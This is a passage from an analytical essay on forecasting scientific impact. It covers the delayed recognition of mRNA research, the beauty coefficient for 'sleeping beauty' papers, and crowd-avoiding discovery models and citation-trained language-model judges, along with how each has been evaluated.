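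Weissman recalled, in a newspaper profile excerpted on Slashdot, that most of their grant applications failed and that reviewers said mRNA would not make a good treatment. The 2005 paper does, however, acknowledge three grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

Pederson's *Tributaries of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* reports that three journals rejected the paper before *Immunity* published it, including one that considered it "an incremental advancement". *From rejection to the Nobel Prize* quotes reviewers for *Nature* and *Science* who called the work "not novel", but Times Higher Education reports that *Nature*'s editors rejected it without review. According to Times Higher Education's *How academia shunned the science behind the Covid vaccine*, a Penn colleague who asked Weissman why the leading journals weren't publishing the work remembers being told that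 no one believed the data. Another laboratory could have answered that doubt by repeating the experiment, but no experiment available in 2005 could have settled whether mRNA would make a good drug.

The claim that hardly anyone cited the paper is harder to confirm. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that for a long time the paper received just a few citations a year. Academia Europaea's *Karikó Katalin* lists 995 citations and the index Exaly lists 1,650, but neither gives a date for its count or a breakdown by year, so the totals don't show how many came before 2020.

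The citation record of a companion paper gives some reason to doubt the popular story that the 2005 paper was long ignored. In 2004 Karikó, Weissman and others reported that mRNA activates one of the immune sensors they studied again in 2005. MTMT, a Hungarian publication database, records 31 to 63 citations of that paper each year from 2005 to 2025, with no surge after 2020. If the 2005 paper had similar readers, immunologists were citing it all along, but most of the field missed its use in medicine.

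Some companies saw that use fairly early. According to PharmaVoice, Karikó and Weissman patented their work and founded a company in 2006, and the technology eventually reached BioNTech and Moderna even though Penn licensed the patents elsewhere. By 2010 several companies were developing mRNA. Inventors and scientists often notice different papers. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) measured delayed recognition separately in patents and in papers and found almost no correlation between the two (0.09).

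The Nobel Prize came in 2023, 18 years after the paper. *Interdisciplinarity* (2018) puts the usual gap between a prizewinning paper and its prize at around 20 years, so the wait is not itself a sign of neglect.

### What a forecaster in 2005 would have been rewarded for saying

Suppose a forecaster in 2005 had to predict how popular research on mRNA medicine would become. *Messenger RNA-Based Therapeutics and Vaccines* reports fewer than 200 papers a year on the subject from 2000 to 2019, then 3,361 in 2021 and nearly 5,000 in 2022.

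| Horizon | What had happened by then | Forecast that would have scored well |
|---|---|---|
| Two years (2007) | Fewer than 200 papers a year | mRNA medicine remains a small specialty |
| Five years (2010) | Still fewer than 200 papers a year, but several companies at work | mRNA medicine remains a small specialty |
| Twenty years (2025) | Thousands of papers a year at the peak, two major vaccines and a Nobel Prize | mRNA medicine becomes a major topic |

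The pessimist who expected little from mRNA by 2010 was not being foolish, and the same forecast would have held even over 14 years. The optimist's twenty-year forecast came true largely because of a pandemic whose timing nobody could have predicted in 2005, and it also depended on other people's work. Pederson points to better fat droplets for carrying mRNA into cells, and to the group at the National Institutes of Health that worked out how to hold the coronavirus spike protein in a stable shape.

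Consensus on this work did form eventually, so a model trained on citations from the first twenty years after publication would have had a better label to learn from than one trained on the first five. But such a model can learn only from papers at least twenty years old, written when science had different tools and fashions. Even twenty years would have been too short for Mendel's work.

Waiting does not help when the consensus stays wrong or never forms. The March 2020 hydroxychloroquine trial looks better the longer its citations are counted, and the structural-genomics groups will never gain citations for papers they did not write. Correcting these failures requires evidence from outside the citation record, such as a repeat of the experiment or a count of the people who use the result.

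### Measuring delayed recognition

Citation researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little notice for years and then suddenly becomes widely cited. Earlier studies had to choose how many quiet years and how many later citations a paper needed to qualify. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) avoided these choices with a score called the beauty coefficient, B.

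To calculate it, draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year up to the peak, measure how far the paper fell below the line, and divide that gap by the year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. B is the sum:

B = Σ [ (c_m − c₀) × t/m + c₀ − c_t ] / max(1, c_t), for t = 0 to m

Here c_t is the number of citations t years after publication, and m is the year with the most citations. The following paper is invented:

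| Years after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Gap divided by citations | 0 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 0 |

The last row adds up to a B of 19.5. A paper scores 0 if its citations follow the line exactly or peak in its first year, and below 0 if they rise fast and then level off. The 2004 mRNA paper was far from a sleeping beauty. It reached 59 citations in 2006 and peaked at 63 in 2012, which gives it a B of about −1.9 on MTMT's figures.

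Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers and found no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so how common sleeping beauties are depends on the cutoff. The top 1% (roughly 224,000 papers) scored at least 33, and the top 1,000 scored at least 318. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 chemistry paper whose citations began rising sharply in 2002. Ke and colleagues concluded that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, while *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls delayed recognition more or less rare. Both descriptions are reasonable, because most papers peak early but a long tail of papers peaks later.

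One paper in the tail is about delayed recognition itself. Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing, published it in 1980, and it had about 10 citations by 2004. It now has more than 200 and a B of about 160, according to *The man who studied delayed recognition, and then suffered it* (2026).

Late recognition often comes from another field. For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. A model trained on one field's citations could therefore miss these papers even with a very long horizon.

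*Awakening Sleeping Beauties from articles on mRNA vaccines against COVID-19* (Chaleplioglou, Selinopoulou and colleagues, 2025) applied the score to 272 papers on mRNA vaccines and identified 28 sleeping beauties. The 2005 paper is not on the list, though it may not have been one of the 272. The threshold was low, at a B of 7, and only seven of the 28 would be in Ke and colleagues' top 1%. Three of the 28 were published in 2020, so they can hardly have gone unnoticed for long.

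The beauty coefficient (B), which measures delayed recognition, can detect only work that eventually becomes popular. A paper that receives one citation two years after publication, and none before or since, scores 0.5 whether it was brilliant or worthless. B therefore captures work that was recognised late but misses work on which consensus never forms.

Neural networks also show that popularity can come and go. An influential 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams helped make them fashionable, but by the early 2000s most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods. In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, and researchers soon changed their minds. Much of the basic design was over twenty years old, but the team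 also had over a million labelled images and fast graphics processors. Earlier researchers lacked these, so the sceptics had been partly right about what neural networks could do at the time. A forecaster who predicted in 1990 that neural networks would be popular would have been right about 1995, wrong about 2005 and right about 2015, so a longer horizon does not always bring a forecast closer to the truth.

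### The outsiders nobody remembers

People retell stories of outsiders who turned out to be right and forget most of those who were wrong, which can make rejection look like a sign of quality. Suppose experts reject 1,000 ideas, of which 20 would have worked, and favour another 1,000, of which 200 would have worked. Someone could collect 20 true stories of experts rejecting a good idea, yet a favoured idea would still be ten times as likely to work as a rejected one.

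Backing a few of the rejected ideas could still make sense at those odds, because others are unlikely to pursue them and a success might be worth a lot. But the decision depends on how often such ideas work, which no one can estimate from stories about the successes.

The stories also leave out some good ideas. Good Science Project's *Reupping an Article on Katalin Kariko* raises a concern about "invisible Karikós", researchers with promising but unpopular ideas who left academia before anyone could find out whether they were right. They are a reason to think that consensus is wrong more often than the famous cases show. But they don't show that a typical neglected idea is good, because the researchers who left with bad ideas are just as invisible.

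Citation studies have the same gap. Ke and colleagues' main database held 35.2 million papers, and they left out the 12.8 million that had no citations. Chaleplioglou and colleagues started from papers that vaccine researchers cited in 2020, and required at least 30 citations from before that year. Their 28 out of 272 is therefore weak evidence of how likely a neglected mRNA paper was to become important later. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that a deeply neglected paper's chance of being recognised falls rapidly the longer it is neglected.

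Pederson follows the cancer researcher Judah Folkman in calling researchers persistent rather than obstinate when they sense a reasonable probability of being right. This test is hard to apply in advance because obstinate people also think they are probably right. A funder could learn more by recording every proposal it rejected and later checking what became of the ideas. Blind reviews of unusual AI proposals have a similar advantage because the reviewers score the bad proposals along with the good ones.

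In 2005 the best reason to support Karikó and Weissman was that their experiments showed a large drop in inflammation, which another laboratory could have tried to reproduce. Being rejected by three journals did not make their work more worth supporting.

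## Materials and drug predictions that follow or avoid the crowd

Researchers can also miss a discovery because none of them has read all the relevant evidence. In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers linked thick blood to Raynaud's disorder, in which fingers and toes go numb in the cold. Another set, by different researchers, showed that fish oil makes blood less thick. He suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil, and later experiments supported the idea.

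Swanson found this gap by reading. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, describe a model that can search for such gaps across millions of papers. It uses both what each paper is about and who wrote it. They first used the model to predict what scientists would study next, then reversed it to find promising ideas that scientists were unlikely to have.

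### How a random walk imitates a scientist

The model is a network of authors, materials and properties. A material is a chemical compound or a drug. A property is something useful a material might do, such as generating electricity from heat or treating asthma. Each paper links its authors to every material and property in its title or abstract.

A random walk through the network works as follows:

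1. Start at a property, such as ferroelectricity, a kind of electric polarisation that can be reversed.
2. Pick a random paper that mentions it.
3. Pick a random author or material from that paper.
4. Pick a random paper that contains this author or material, and continue in the same way for up to 20 steps.

A step from one author to another represents a conversation between collaborators, and a step from one material to another represents reading. For example, a scientist who has worked with the compound lead titanate and now studies ferroelectricity is more likely than most to ask whether lead titanate is ferroelectric. If that scientist then writes a paper with someone who knows sodium nitrite, the same question about sodium nitrite becomes more likely too. A walk rarely crosses between two fields that share no scientists.

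For each property, Sourati and Evans ran 250,000 walks over the previous five years of papers. They adjusted the odds so that each step was equally likely to land on an author or a material, because authors make up 94% of the materials network and over 99.95% of the drug network.

They used the network to make predictions in two ways. The simpler one calculates the probability that a walk from the property reaches a material through one or two authors. Suppose a walk from ferroelectricity reaches Ana with probability 0.10 and Ben with probability 0.05, and the next step reaches lead titanate with probability 0.2 from Ana and 0.4 from Ben. Lead titanate then scores 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.04.

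The other method treats each walk as a sentence. Sourati and Evans deleted the authors from these sentences, then processed them with Word2Vec, a program that represents words as lists of numbers and gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. They then ranked materials by their similarity to the property. Although the authors were deleted, they had affected which materials ended up close together. With either method, the 50 highest-ranked materials are the predictions.

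### Predicting discoveries from 2001 and 2020

To test the model, Sourati and Evans gave it only papers from before a chosen date and compared its predictions with what happened afterwards. They measured precision, the share of predictions that came true, and compared it with that of an earlier model that applied Word2Vec to abstracts without using author information.

| | Energy materials | New uses for drugs | COVID-19 |
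|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions made as of | 2001 | 2001 | Start of 2020 |
| Candidates | About 100,000 compounds | About 4,000 approved drugs | About 4,000 approved drugs |
| What counted as a discovery | First paper to mention the compound with the property | Link between drug and disease in an expert-curated database | Drug included in a registered COVID-19 study |
| Result | Precision about 100% higher than the text-only model | Precision 43% higher | 36% to 38% of predictions correct within a year, compared with 10% |

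The energy test covered three properties and the drug test covered 100 diseases. By July 2021 the COVID-19 figure had reached 42%, compared with 12% for the text-only model. Going from 10% to between 36% and 38% is an increase of 260% to 280%, so the 350% to 400% improvement that Sourati and Evans report for COVID-19 is too high.

Information about authors explains only part of these gains. Walks that ignored authors and moved only between materials still did substantially better than the text-only model. Sourati and Evans suspect that vague words in the abstracts made the text-only model's predictions worse. They also tried a different kind of neural network, and adding authors raised its precision from 48% to 62% for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. Precision rose from 50% to 58% for ferroelectric materials and from 58% to 74% for photovoltaic materials, which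 turn light into electricity.

The model could also predict who would make the discoveries. Of the 50 scientists it ranked highest for thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials, 40% published a discovery of that kind within a year. The figure was 20% for photovoltaics. Sourati and Evans warn that someone could use such a system as a "scoop machine" to get to other people's answers first, which would add to the racing already common in fields like structural biology.

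A more useful application would be to estimate how soon others will reach a result, the λ in the formula for counterfactual value. Sourati and Evans measured the overlap between scientists who had published on a property and scientists who had mentioned a material. Greater overlap generally meant earlier discovery. The correlation was statistically significant for 67 of the 100 diseases and had the expected sign in 66 of them. But it averaged only −0.18 across the 67, so the overlap is a weak guide to the timing of any one discovery.

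### What it means for a drug to enter a trial

A drug counted as a correct COVID-19 prediction if a registered study included it, whatever the study found. Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone would both count as successes, although only dexamethasone saved lives. The 36% to 38% therefore measures how well the model predicted what scientists would test. Sourati and Evans acknowledge this and attribute the model's success to "predicting human predictions".

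The list of correct predictions supports this reading. The new model found 19 drugs or other substances that the text-only model missed, including oxygen, ethanol, calcium, silver, zinc and vitamin D. Most appear in thousands of papers, and oxygen appears in over 90,000. Doctors give oxygen to many severely ill COVID-19 patients anyway, so its presence in a study is weak evidence of a new idea. The text-only model found four drugs that the new model missed, including nitazoxanide, which had only 138 mentions but went into more than 20 registered studies. The test counts nitazoxanide the same as silver, which went into one study.

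Scientists do have reasons for choosing a drug, so its entry into a trial is some evidence that it is promising. For example, researchers began testing progesterone, a sex hormone, because it reduces inflammation and men were dying of COVID-19 at higher rates than women. The random walks reached progesterone by a similar route, through papers on viruses, immunity, sex differences and reproduction. They had already picked up 75% of the papers from 2015 to 2019 that the researchers cited. But a model that follows scientists' reasoning this closely will also reproduce their mistakes.

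About 7% of the candidate drugs had entered a COVID-19 study by August 2021, so picking at random would have been right about 7% of the time. The new model predicted scientists' choices far better than that. To test whether it can also predict which drugs work, one could take only the drugs that went through large randomised trials and check whether the model ranked those that worked above those that failed.

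The energy test has a similar weakness. It counts the first paper to mention a compound together with a property as a discovery, even if the paper reports that the compound is a poor thermoelectric. The drug test is somewhat better because expert curators had to judge that the literature supported each link.

### Reversing the model

Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, set out a version of the model that avoids the crowd. It gives each material two scores. One is plausibility, which is the material's similarity to the property according to the text-only model. The other is distance, which is the number of steps in the shortest path between the two through the network of papers and authors. After putting both on a common scale, where 0 is average, it combines them:

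score = β × distance + (1 − |β|) × plausibility

At β = 0, only plausibility affects the model's predictions. A negative β favours materials close to current experts, so the model imitates scientists, while a positive β favours materials far from them. At β = −1 or 1, plausibility has no effect.

Here is an invented example with three possible treatments for Raynaud's disorder:

| Candidate | Distance | Plausibility | Score at β = −0.3 | Score at β = 0.3 |
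|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that Raynaud's specialists know well | −1.0 | 1.2 | **1.14** | 0.54 |
| Fish oil | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.39 | **0.87** |
| Compound from an unrelated field | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.30 | −0.10 |

At β = −0.3 the familiar drug comes first, and at 0.3 fish oil does. At 0.8 the unrelated compound comes first, with a score of 1.4, although it is the least plausible of the three. The method therefore works only if some range of β gives predictions that are hard for scientists to find but still good.

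Even within that range, distance from current experts has a drawback that the score leaves out. If nobody knows both the material and the property, others are unlikely to find the link soon, which lowers λ and raises the counterfactual value of investigating it. But a newcomer may have to learn two fields before testing the link. That lowers μ, the newcomer's own rate of finishing, and reduces the value.

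### Do the predictions stay promising?

As β rose, scientists made fewer of the predicted discoveries. They also took longer, on average, to make them for the energy materials and for 70% of the diseases other than COVID-19. By the end of the study, scientists had not tested any of the COVID-19 predictions made with β above 0.4.

These results show that the model can identify ideas that scientists won't pursue soon, but not that the ideas are good, because scientists also avoid bad ones. To judge the quality of predictions nobody had tested, Sourati and Evans used theoretical scores. For thermoelectric materials, they used the power factor from physics simulations. For ferroelectric materials, they used calculated polarisation, which was available for 167 compounds, and gave the rest a score of zero. For diseases, they measured how close a drug's target proteins were to the disease's proteins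 in a network of protein interactions. In total, 178 of the 404 properties had theoretical scores.

They then calculated an "expectation gap" for each property:

gap = average β of plausible predictions − average β of discovered predictions

A prediction counted as plausible if its theoretical score was above the average for materials that scientists really did discover. Most properties had a positive gap, which Sourati and Evans take as a sign that predictions further from the crowd are more plausible. But a positive gap doesn't require that. Take these invented figures:

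| β | Share of predictions discovered | Share of predictions plausible |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 30% | 60% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 40% |

The average β is about −0.13 for discovered predictions and −0.05 for plausible ones, a gap of 0.08. Plausibility falls all the way down the table, but discovery falls faster, which makes the gap positive.

Sourati and Evans also estimated, for each β, the probability that a prediction would be both plausible and undiscovered. The best value varied between properties, but a β of 0.2 to 0.3 was the most consistently promising. Their detailed results for 176 diseases allow a rough check on this. Averaging them gives:

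| β | Share of predictions discovered | Average protein-network score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 0.19 |

At β = 0, when the model ignores the experts, scientists already fail to discover 85% of its predictions. Raising β to 0.2 increases that share by only about two percentage points, while the protein-network score falls for 136 of the 176 diseases and rises for 36. For most diseases, then, actively avoiding the crowd had little benefit over ignoring it, and the predictions looked slightly worse.

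One exception is alopecia (hair loss), for which the score rose from 0.15 to 0.20 between β = 0 and β = 0.4, while the share of predictions discovered fell from 37% to 25%. Sourati and Evans also report a striking rise in the theoretical scores of thermoelectric materials as the model moved from imitating scientists to avoiding them. They suggest that scientists have overworked the familiar areas of such fields.

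The University of Chicago's *Human-aware A.I. helps accelerate scientific discoveries, new research shows* says the crowd-avoiding predictions are, on average, better than human discoveries. This comparison uses theoretical scores and is not quite fair, because the model's predictions are the top of a long ranking, while the human discoveries include everything scientists published, however marginal.

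The theoretical scores are also a limited measure of quality. A drug may act on the right proteins and still fail because it has the wrong effect on those proteins, is toxic or never reaches the right tissue. Sourati and Evans call the scores conservative because they rely on theories that scientists already accept and could use themselves. A high score for an overlooked material is therefore more impressive, but a material that works for reasons nobody understands yet could score poorly.

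### Laboratory tests and later work

Shortly after the 2023 paper, Evans said in Axios' *AI is speeding up scientific discoveries and helping to spot new ideas* that the findings matter only if they deliver results, and that he was working with several laboratories to design experiments. No laboratory results for the crowd-avoiding predictions seem to have appeared since, so the evidence for them still comes mostly from simulations and protein networks.

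Scientists may also be reluctant to try such ideas. In a more recent paper, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), Bao, Wu, Evans and colleagues used language models to generate hypotheses from the questions in recent papers, and 6,749 of those papers' authors rated them. These scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own. Their willingness also depended about two and a half times as much on a hypothesis's probability of being true as on its novelty.

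Some of this caution is reasonable. The authors had already studied these questions, so a hypothesis close to their own conclusion may have looked probable because they had evidence for it. Still, expert ratings will tend to favour ideas from inside a field, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to judge ideas from outside it.

A different team, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), has since put crowd avoidance to a more demanding test in AI research. In *The Alien Space of Science*, they found that Sourati and Evans's network approach largely fails there. The original method needs a field of narrow specialists, but machine-learning researchers publish on so many subjects that almost any two ideas are within two steps of each other, so distance provides very little information.

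Artiles and colleagues replaced the network with two trained models. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring ideas, such as a training technique or a way of evaluating results. One model scores how well a set of ideas fits together in a single paper. The other compares the set with the past work of nearly 40,000 authors to estimate whether any group of them is in a position to think of it. A parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the second score, and higher values favour sets that no group is likely to think of.

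For their main test, they rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, ranked 1.14 million combinations of three ideas, and checked how many of the top 10,000 appeared in papers from 2025. The 2025 papers contained 2,424 combinations, of which 1,411 had not appeared in any earlier paper.

| β | 2025 combinations found | New combinations found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
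| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice | 21 | 12 |

Some avoidance helped the model find new combinations, although the improvement from 29 to 40 is small. At β = 0.6 it did only slightly better than chance. This is also an odd way to test crowd avoidance, because every success is an idea that researchers reached by themselves within a year. The combination behind one 2025 paper, *Judge Decoding*, rose from rank 1,489 at β = 0 to first place at β = 0.5. The combination was promising, as the model predicted, but researchers thought of it even though the model had rated that unlikely. Artiles and colleagues accept that a proper test would take years.

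An automated research system also ran small experiments on 40 ideas, ten from each of four methods, and wrote up the results. A language model then compared the reports without knowing which method had produced each idea. Reports on the crowd-avoiding ideas ranked highest on average, at the 63rd percentile, followed by those on ideas chosen by the language models Claude Opus 4.7 (57th) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (50th), and those on random combinations (30th). Before the experiments, human raters had scored the crowd-avoiding ideas and Claude's equally.

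This is closer to a real test than a theoretical score is, because the ideas were tried. But ten ideas per method is very few, and the judge chose the better report rather than checking whether the idea worked. Two of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

The crowd-avoiding method had a clearer advantage in variety. Its 300 ideas were equivalent to about 225 completely different ones. When Claude chose 300 combinations in separate requests, they were equivalent to only about 57. But the figure rose to 198 when Claude chose all 300 in one go and could see what it had already picked. Much of the method's advantage therefore came from how Artiles and colleagues had prompted Claude.

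## Models trained on citations and journal decisions

A language model can read a paper's abstract, whereas a network of authors and materials uses very little of what the paper contains. Several teams have trained language models to predict how a research community will receive a paper. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to pick the more cited of two papers, then used its choices to train a second model that proposes research ideas.

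### Taste as expected citations

Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact in citations. A paper's potential impact is the number of citations it can expect over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of citations that paper p gains in its first year, c₂(p) the number in its second, and so on. E is the expected value, or the average over all possible outcomes. A model has good judgement if it can tell which of two papers from the same field and period has the higher I(p). It is good at proposing ideas if its ideas have a high I(p) on average. The sum may be infinite for a paper that never stops gaining citations, so the definition compares two papers by the difference between their running totals.

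This definition leaves out whether a result is true, whether anyone benefits from it and whether somebody else would have found it anyway. The March 2020 hydroxychloroquine trial rates very highly under it because the paper was cited so often. The training data are narrower still, because nobody can observe a sum that runs forever. The citation counts date from around December 2025, so a paper from 2024 had at most two years to collect citations, and work that is recognized later counts as a failure.

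Tong and colleagues defend the use of citations with an argument from David Hume. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume argued that taste is more than personal preference, because the joint verdict of qualified judges can set a standard. They also cite Immanuel Kant, who described taste as a shared sense in which people consider how others might judge. Tong and colleagues argue that researchers reach such a verdict by reusing and extending one another's work, and that citations record it.

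The argument has some force, since thousands of researchers deciding what to build on know more between them than any one expert does. But Hume thought a good judge needed practice, wide knowledge for comparison and freedom from prejudice, and he gave special weight to works that readers still admired after centuries. Anyone who publishes a paper can add to a citation count, even by copying a reference from someone else's list. Researchers also find papers by following other people's citations, so their verdicts are far from independent.

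### Training Scientific Judge

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers from a public archive of preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, so that a model couldn't succeed just by choosing older papers or bigger fields. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. Papers with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but papers with 100 and 80 would not, because the lead is only 20%. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

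They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, writes out its reasoning and answers A or B. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. The model makes eight attempts at each pair, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If six of the eight are correct, the average is 0.75, so training raises the likelihood of each correct attempt a little and lowers that of each wrong one by more. If all eight are correct, the model learns nothing from the pair.

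Tong and colleagues call the trained model Scientific Judge. They made several versions, and the two main ones have 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a neural network does.

The usual measure for this task is pairwise accuracy, how often a model picks the correct one of two items. Random guessing scores 50%. Tong and colleagues used a stricter version, in which the model sees each pair twice with the order swapped and must be right both times. Random guessing then scores about 25%, and a model that always picks the first paper scores zero. The smallest model they trained scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after, so much of its improvement probably came from no longer choosing by position.

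The 30-billion-parameter model had no such problem, and its results are more informative:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model from OpenAI, scored 81.6% on the main test with no special training. Scientific Judge got 11 more pairs right per 1,000, which is too small a lead to show that it is better. GPT-5.4 scored higher in computer science (87.5% to 83.5%), and Scientific Judge scored higher in mathematics (89.7% to 84.8%). The training therefore brought a fairly small open model level with a leading commercial one, which is an achievement, but general models can already predict fairly well what gets cited.

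The test on 2025 papers checks whether the judge can predict citations to work newer than its training pairs. The underlying language model might already have seen some of those papers, so Tong and colleagues also looked at 194 pairs published after its release. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory of the papers can't explain the gain. Memory may still help with older papers. In one correct answer, the judge's written reasoning included the claim that Open3D, a software library, already had over 10,000 citations.

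A model could also do well by recognising famous authors or fashionable subjects. To check this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and the same three months. They built another 245 pairs of papers on similar topics, with similarity measured by a program that converts text to numbers. On these two sets, training improved the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. The models evidently learned more than which authors are famous and which fields are popular, although two papers on similar topics can still differ in how fashionable they are.

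Some of what the model learned in one field also carried over to others. A version of the larger model trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics.

### Does the judge recognise value or notice?

Tong and colleagues interpret the results on review scores and online attention as signs of a general scientific judgement. For the review scores, which come from the large machine-learning conference ICLR, the test excluded papers on which reviewers disagreed or felt unsure. It then paired papers from the top tenth of scores with papers from the bottom tenth, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The judge's 88.5% accuracy therefore shows that it can separate papers that reviewers admired from papers they thought very poor, which is a useful but fairly easy task.

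The online attention scores come from Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research in social media, news, blogs, patents and policy documents. Tong and colleagues note that these scores measure attention, not scientific quality or benefit to society. Good work may attract both citations and news coverage, so a model that recognised good work would predict both. But a famous product, a broad topic or a bold claim can also attract both, regardless of how good the work is. The test can't distinguish these explanations because the result would be the same under either.

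The judge's written reasoning gives some support to the less flattering explanation. When the judge chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper about an open-source tool for extracting information from text, its reasoning mentioned Gemini's "brand power". In another case, the reasoning described a paper with machine-checked proofs as "rigorous and valuable", but the judge correctly predicted that a report on the language model Kimi k1.5 would get more citations. Used as advice on what to work on, that prediction would have steered a researcher away from the paper with the proofs, despite the praise. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer, so a few examples can't settle the question.

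A better test would use pairs of findings in which the more cited one is less valuable, such as a famous finding that failed when others repeated it and a less cited one that held up. Training on citations penalises a model for every correct answer on such pairs. Agreement with experienced researchers is a separate test, on which *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports 60% for the model Claude Fable 5 and an estimated 77% for people.

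### A harder test on one topic

*TastyBench*, a small study from December 2025, found that leading models of the time were bad at predicting citations. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, all with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that presented new training algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning. It ranked these by how fast they gained citations over their first 15 months.

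A language model reduced each abstract to a paragraph on the core idea, without the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker models then compared the ideas two at a time, and the Elo system used in chess turned each model's choices into a ranking. The models answered three versions of the question: which project a researcher should pursue, which project a researcher who cared only about citations should pursue, and which paper had gained citations faster. All the models did about equally badly on all three.

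Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, did not help much. The best result came when Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introduction and methods sections, which often reveal how well a method worked. Its ranking then had a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

The two studies chose their pairs differently, so this result isn't directly comparable with the accuracy of over 80%. For the main test of Scientific Judge, Tong and colleagues used only pairs that differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count, so every winner had at least twice as many citations as the loser. The 38 papers in *TastyBench* make 703 possible pairs, many of them much closer than that.

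A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Take a forecaster whose scores have a correlation of 0.525 with true citation rates, and assume that both follow a bell curve. It would order about 68% of all pairs correctly, but its accuracy would depend heavily on how far apart the papers were:

| Gap between the papers' true citation rates, in standard deviations | Pairs in the correct order |
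|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 90% |

The same forecaster could therefore score badly or well, depending on which pairs it had to compare. The choice of pairs is probably not the whole explanation, because the models in *TastyBench* did worse than 0.525 when they saw only the core ideas. They couldn't favour the more popular topic, since all the papers were on the same topic, and they couldn't see the results. Scientific Judge reads ordinary abstracts, which usually report how well the method worked, so much of its accuracy may come from information that nobody has when choosing a project.

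Lack of training is a less likely reason, because GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on Tong and colleagues' pairs without that training. Running Scientific Judge on the *TastyBench* papers would be the most direct check.

*TastyBench* concluded that the models did not have superhuman taste, but it did not call them worse than people, because no people had tried the task. It also warned that citation speed may reflect a team's prestige or computing budget, and that published papers mostly describe experiments that succeeded.

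### What reviewers could predict at NeurIPS 2014

Evidence from peer review suggests that people might have found the *TastyBench* task hard too. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

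Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, compared the reviewers' scores with citations. For 414 accepted papers, the correlation was close to zero, at 0.051 ± 0.049. They also traced what happened to 680 rejected papers, and among these, papers with higher scores tended to get more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

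Part of this may have the same cause as the gap between Scientific Judge and *TastyBench*. Accepted papers had all scored fairly well, so the reviewers' scores varied less and could predict less. *TastyBench* excluded papers with fewer than 20 citations, which probably removed most of the weak papers that reviewers are best at spotting, so an experienced reviewer might score close to zero on it.

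The conclusion that reviewers can't identify good papers also assumes that citations measure how good a paper is. The correlation would be just as low if the reviewers had recognised careful work that the field later ignored. Cortes and Lawrence are cautious about citations and treat them as a measure of impact that leaves out uses in industry and public policy.

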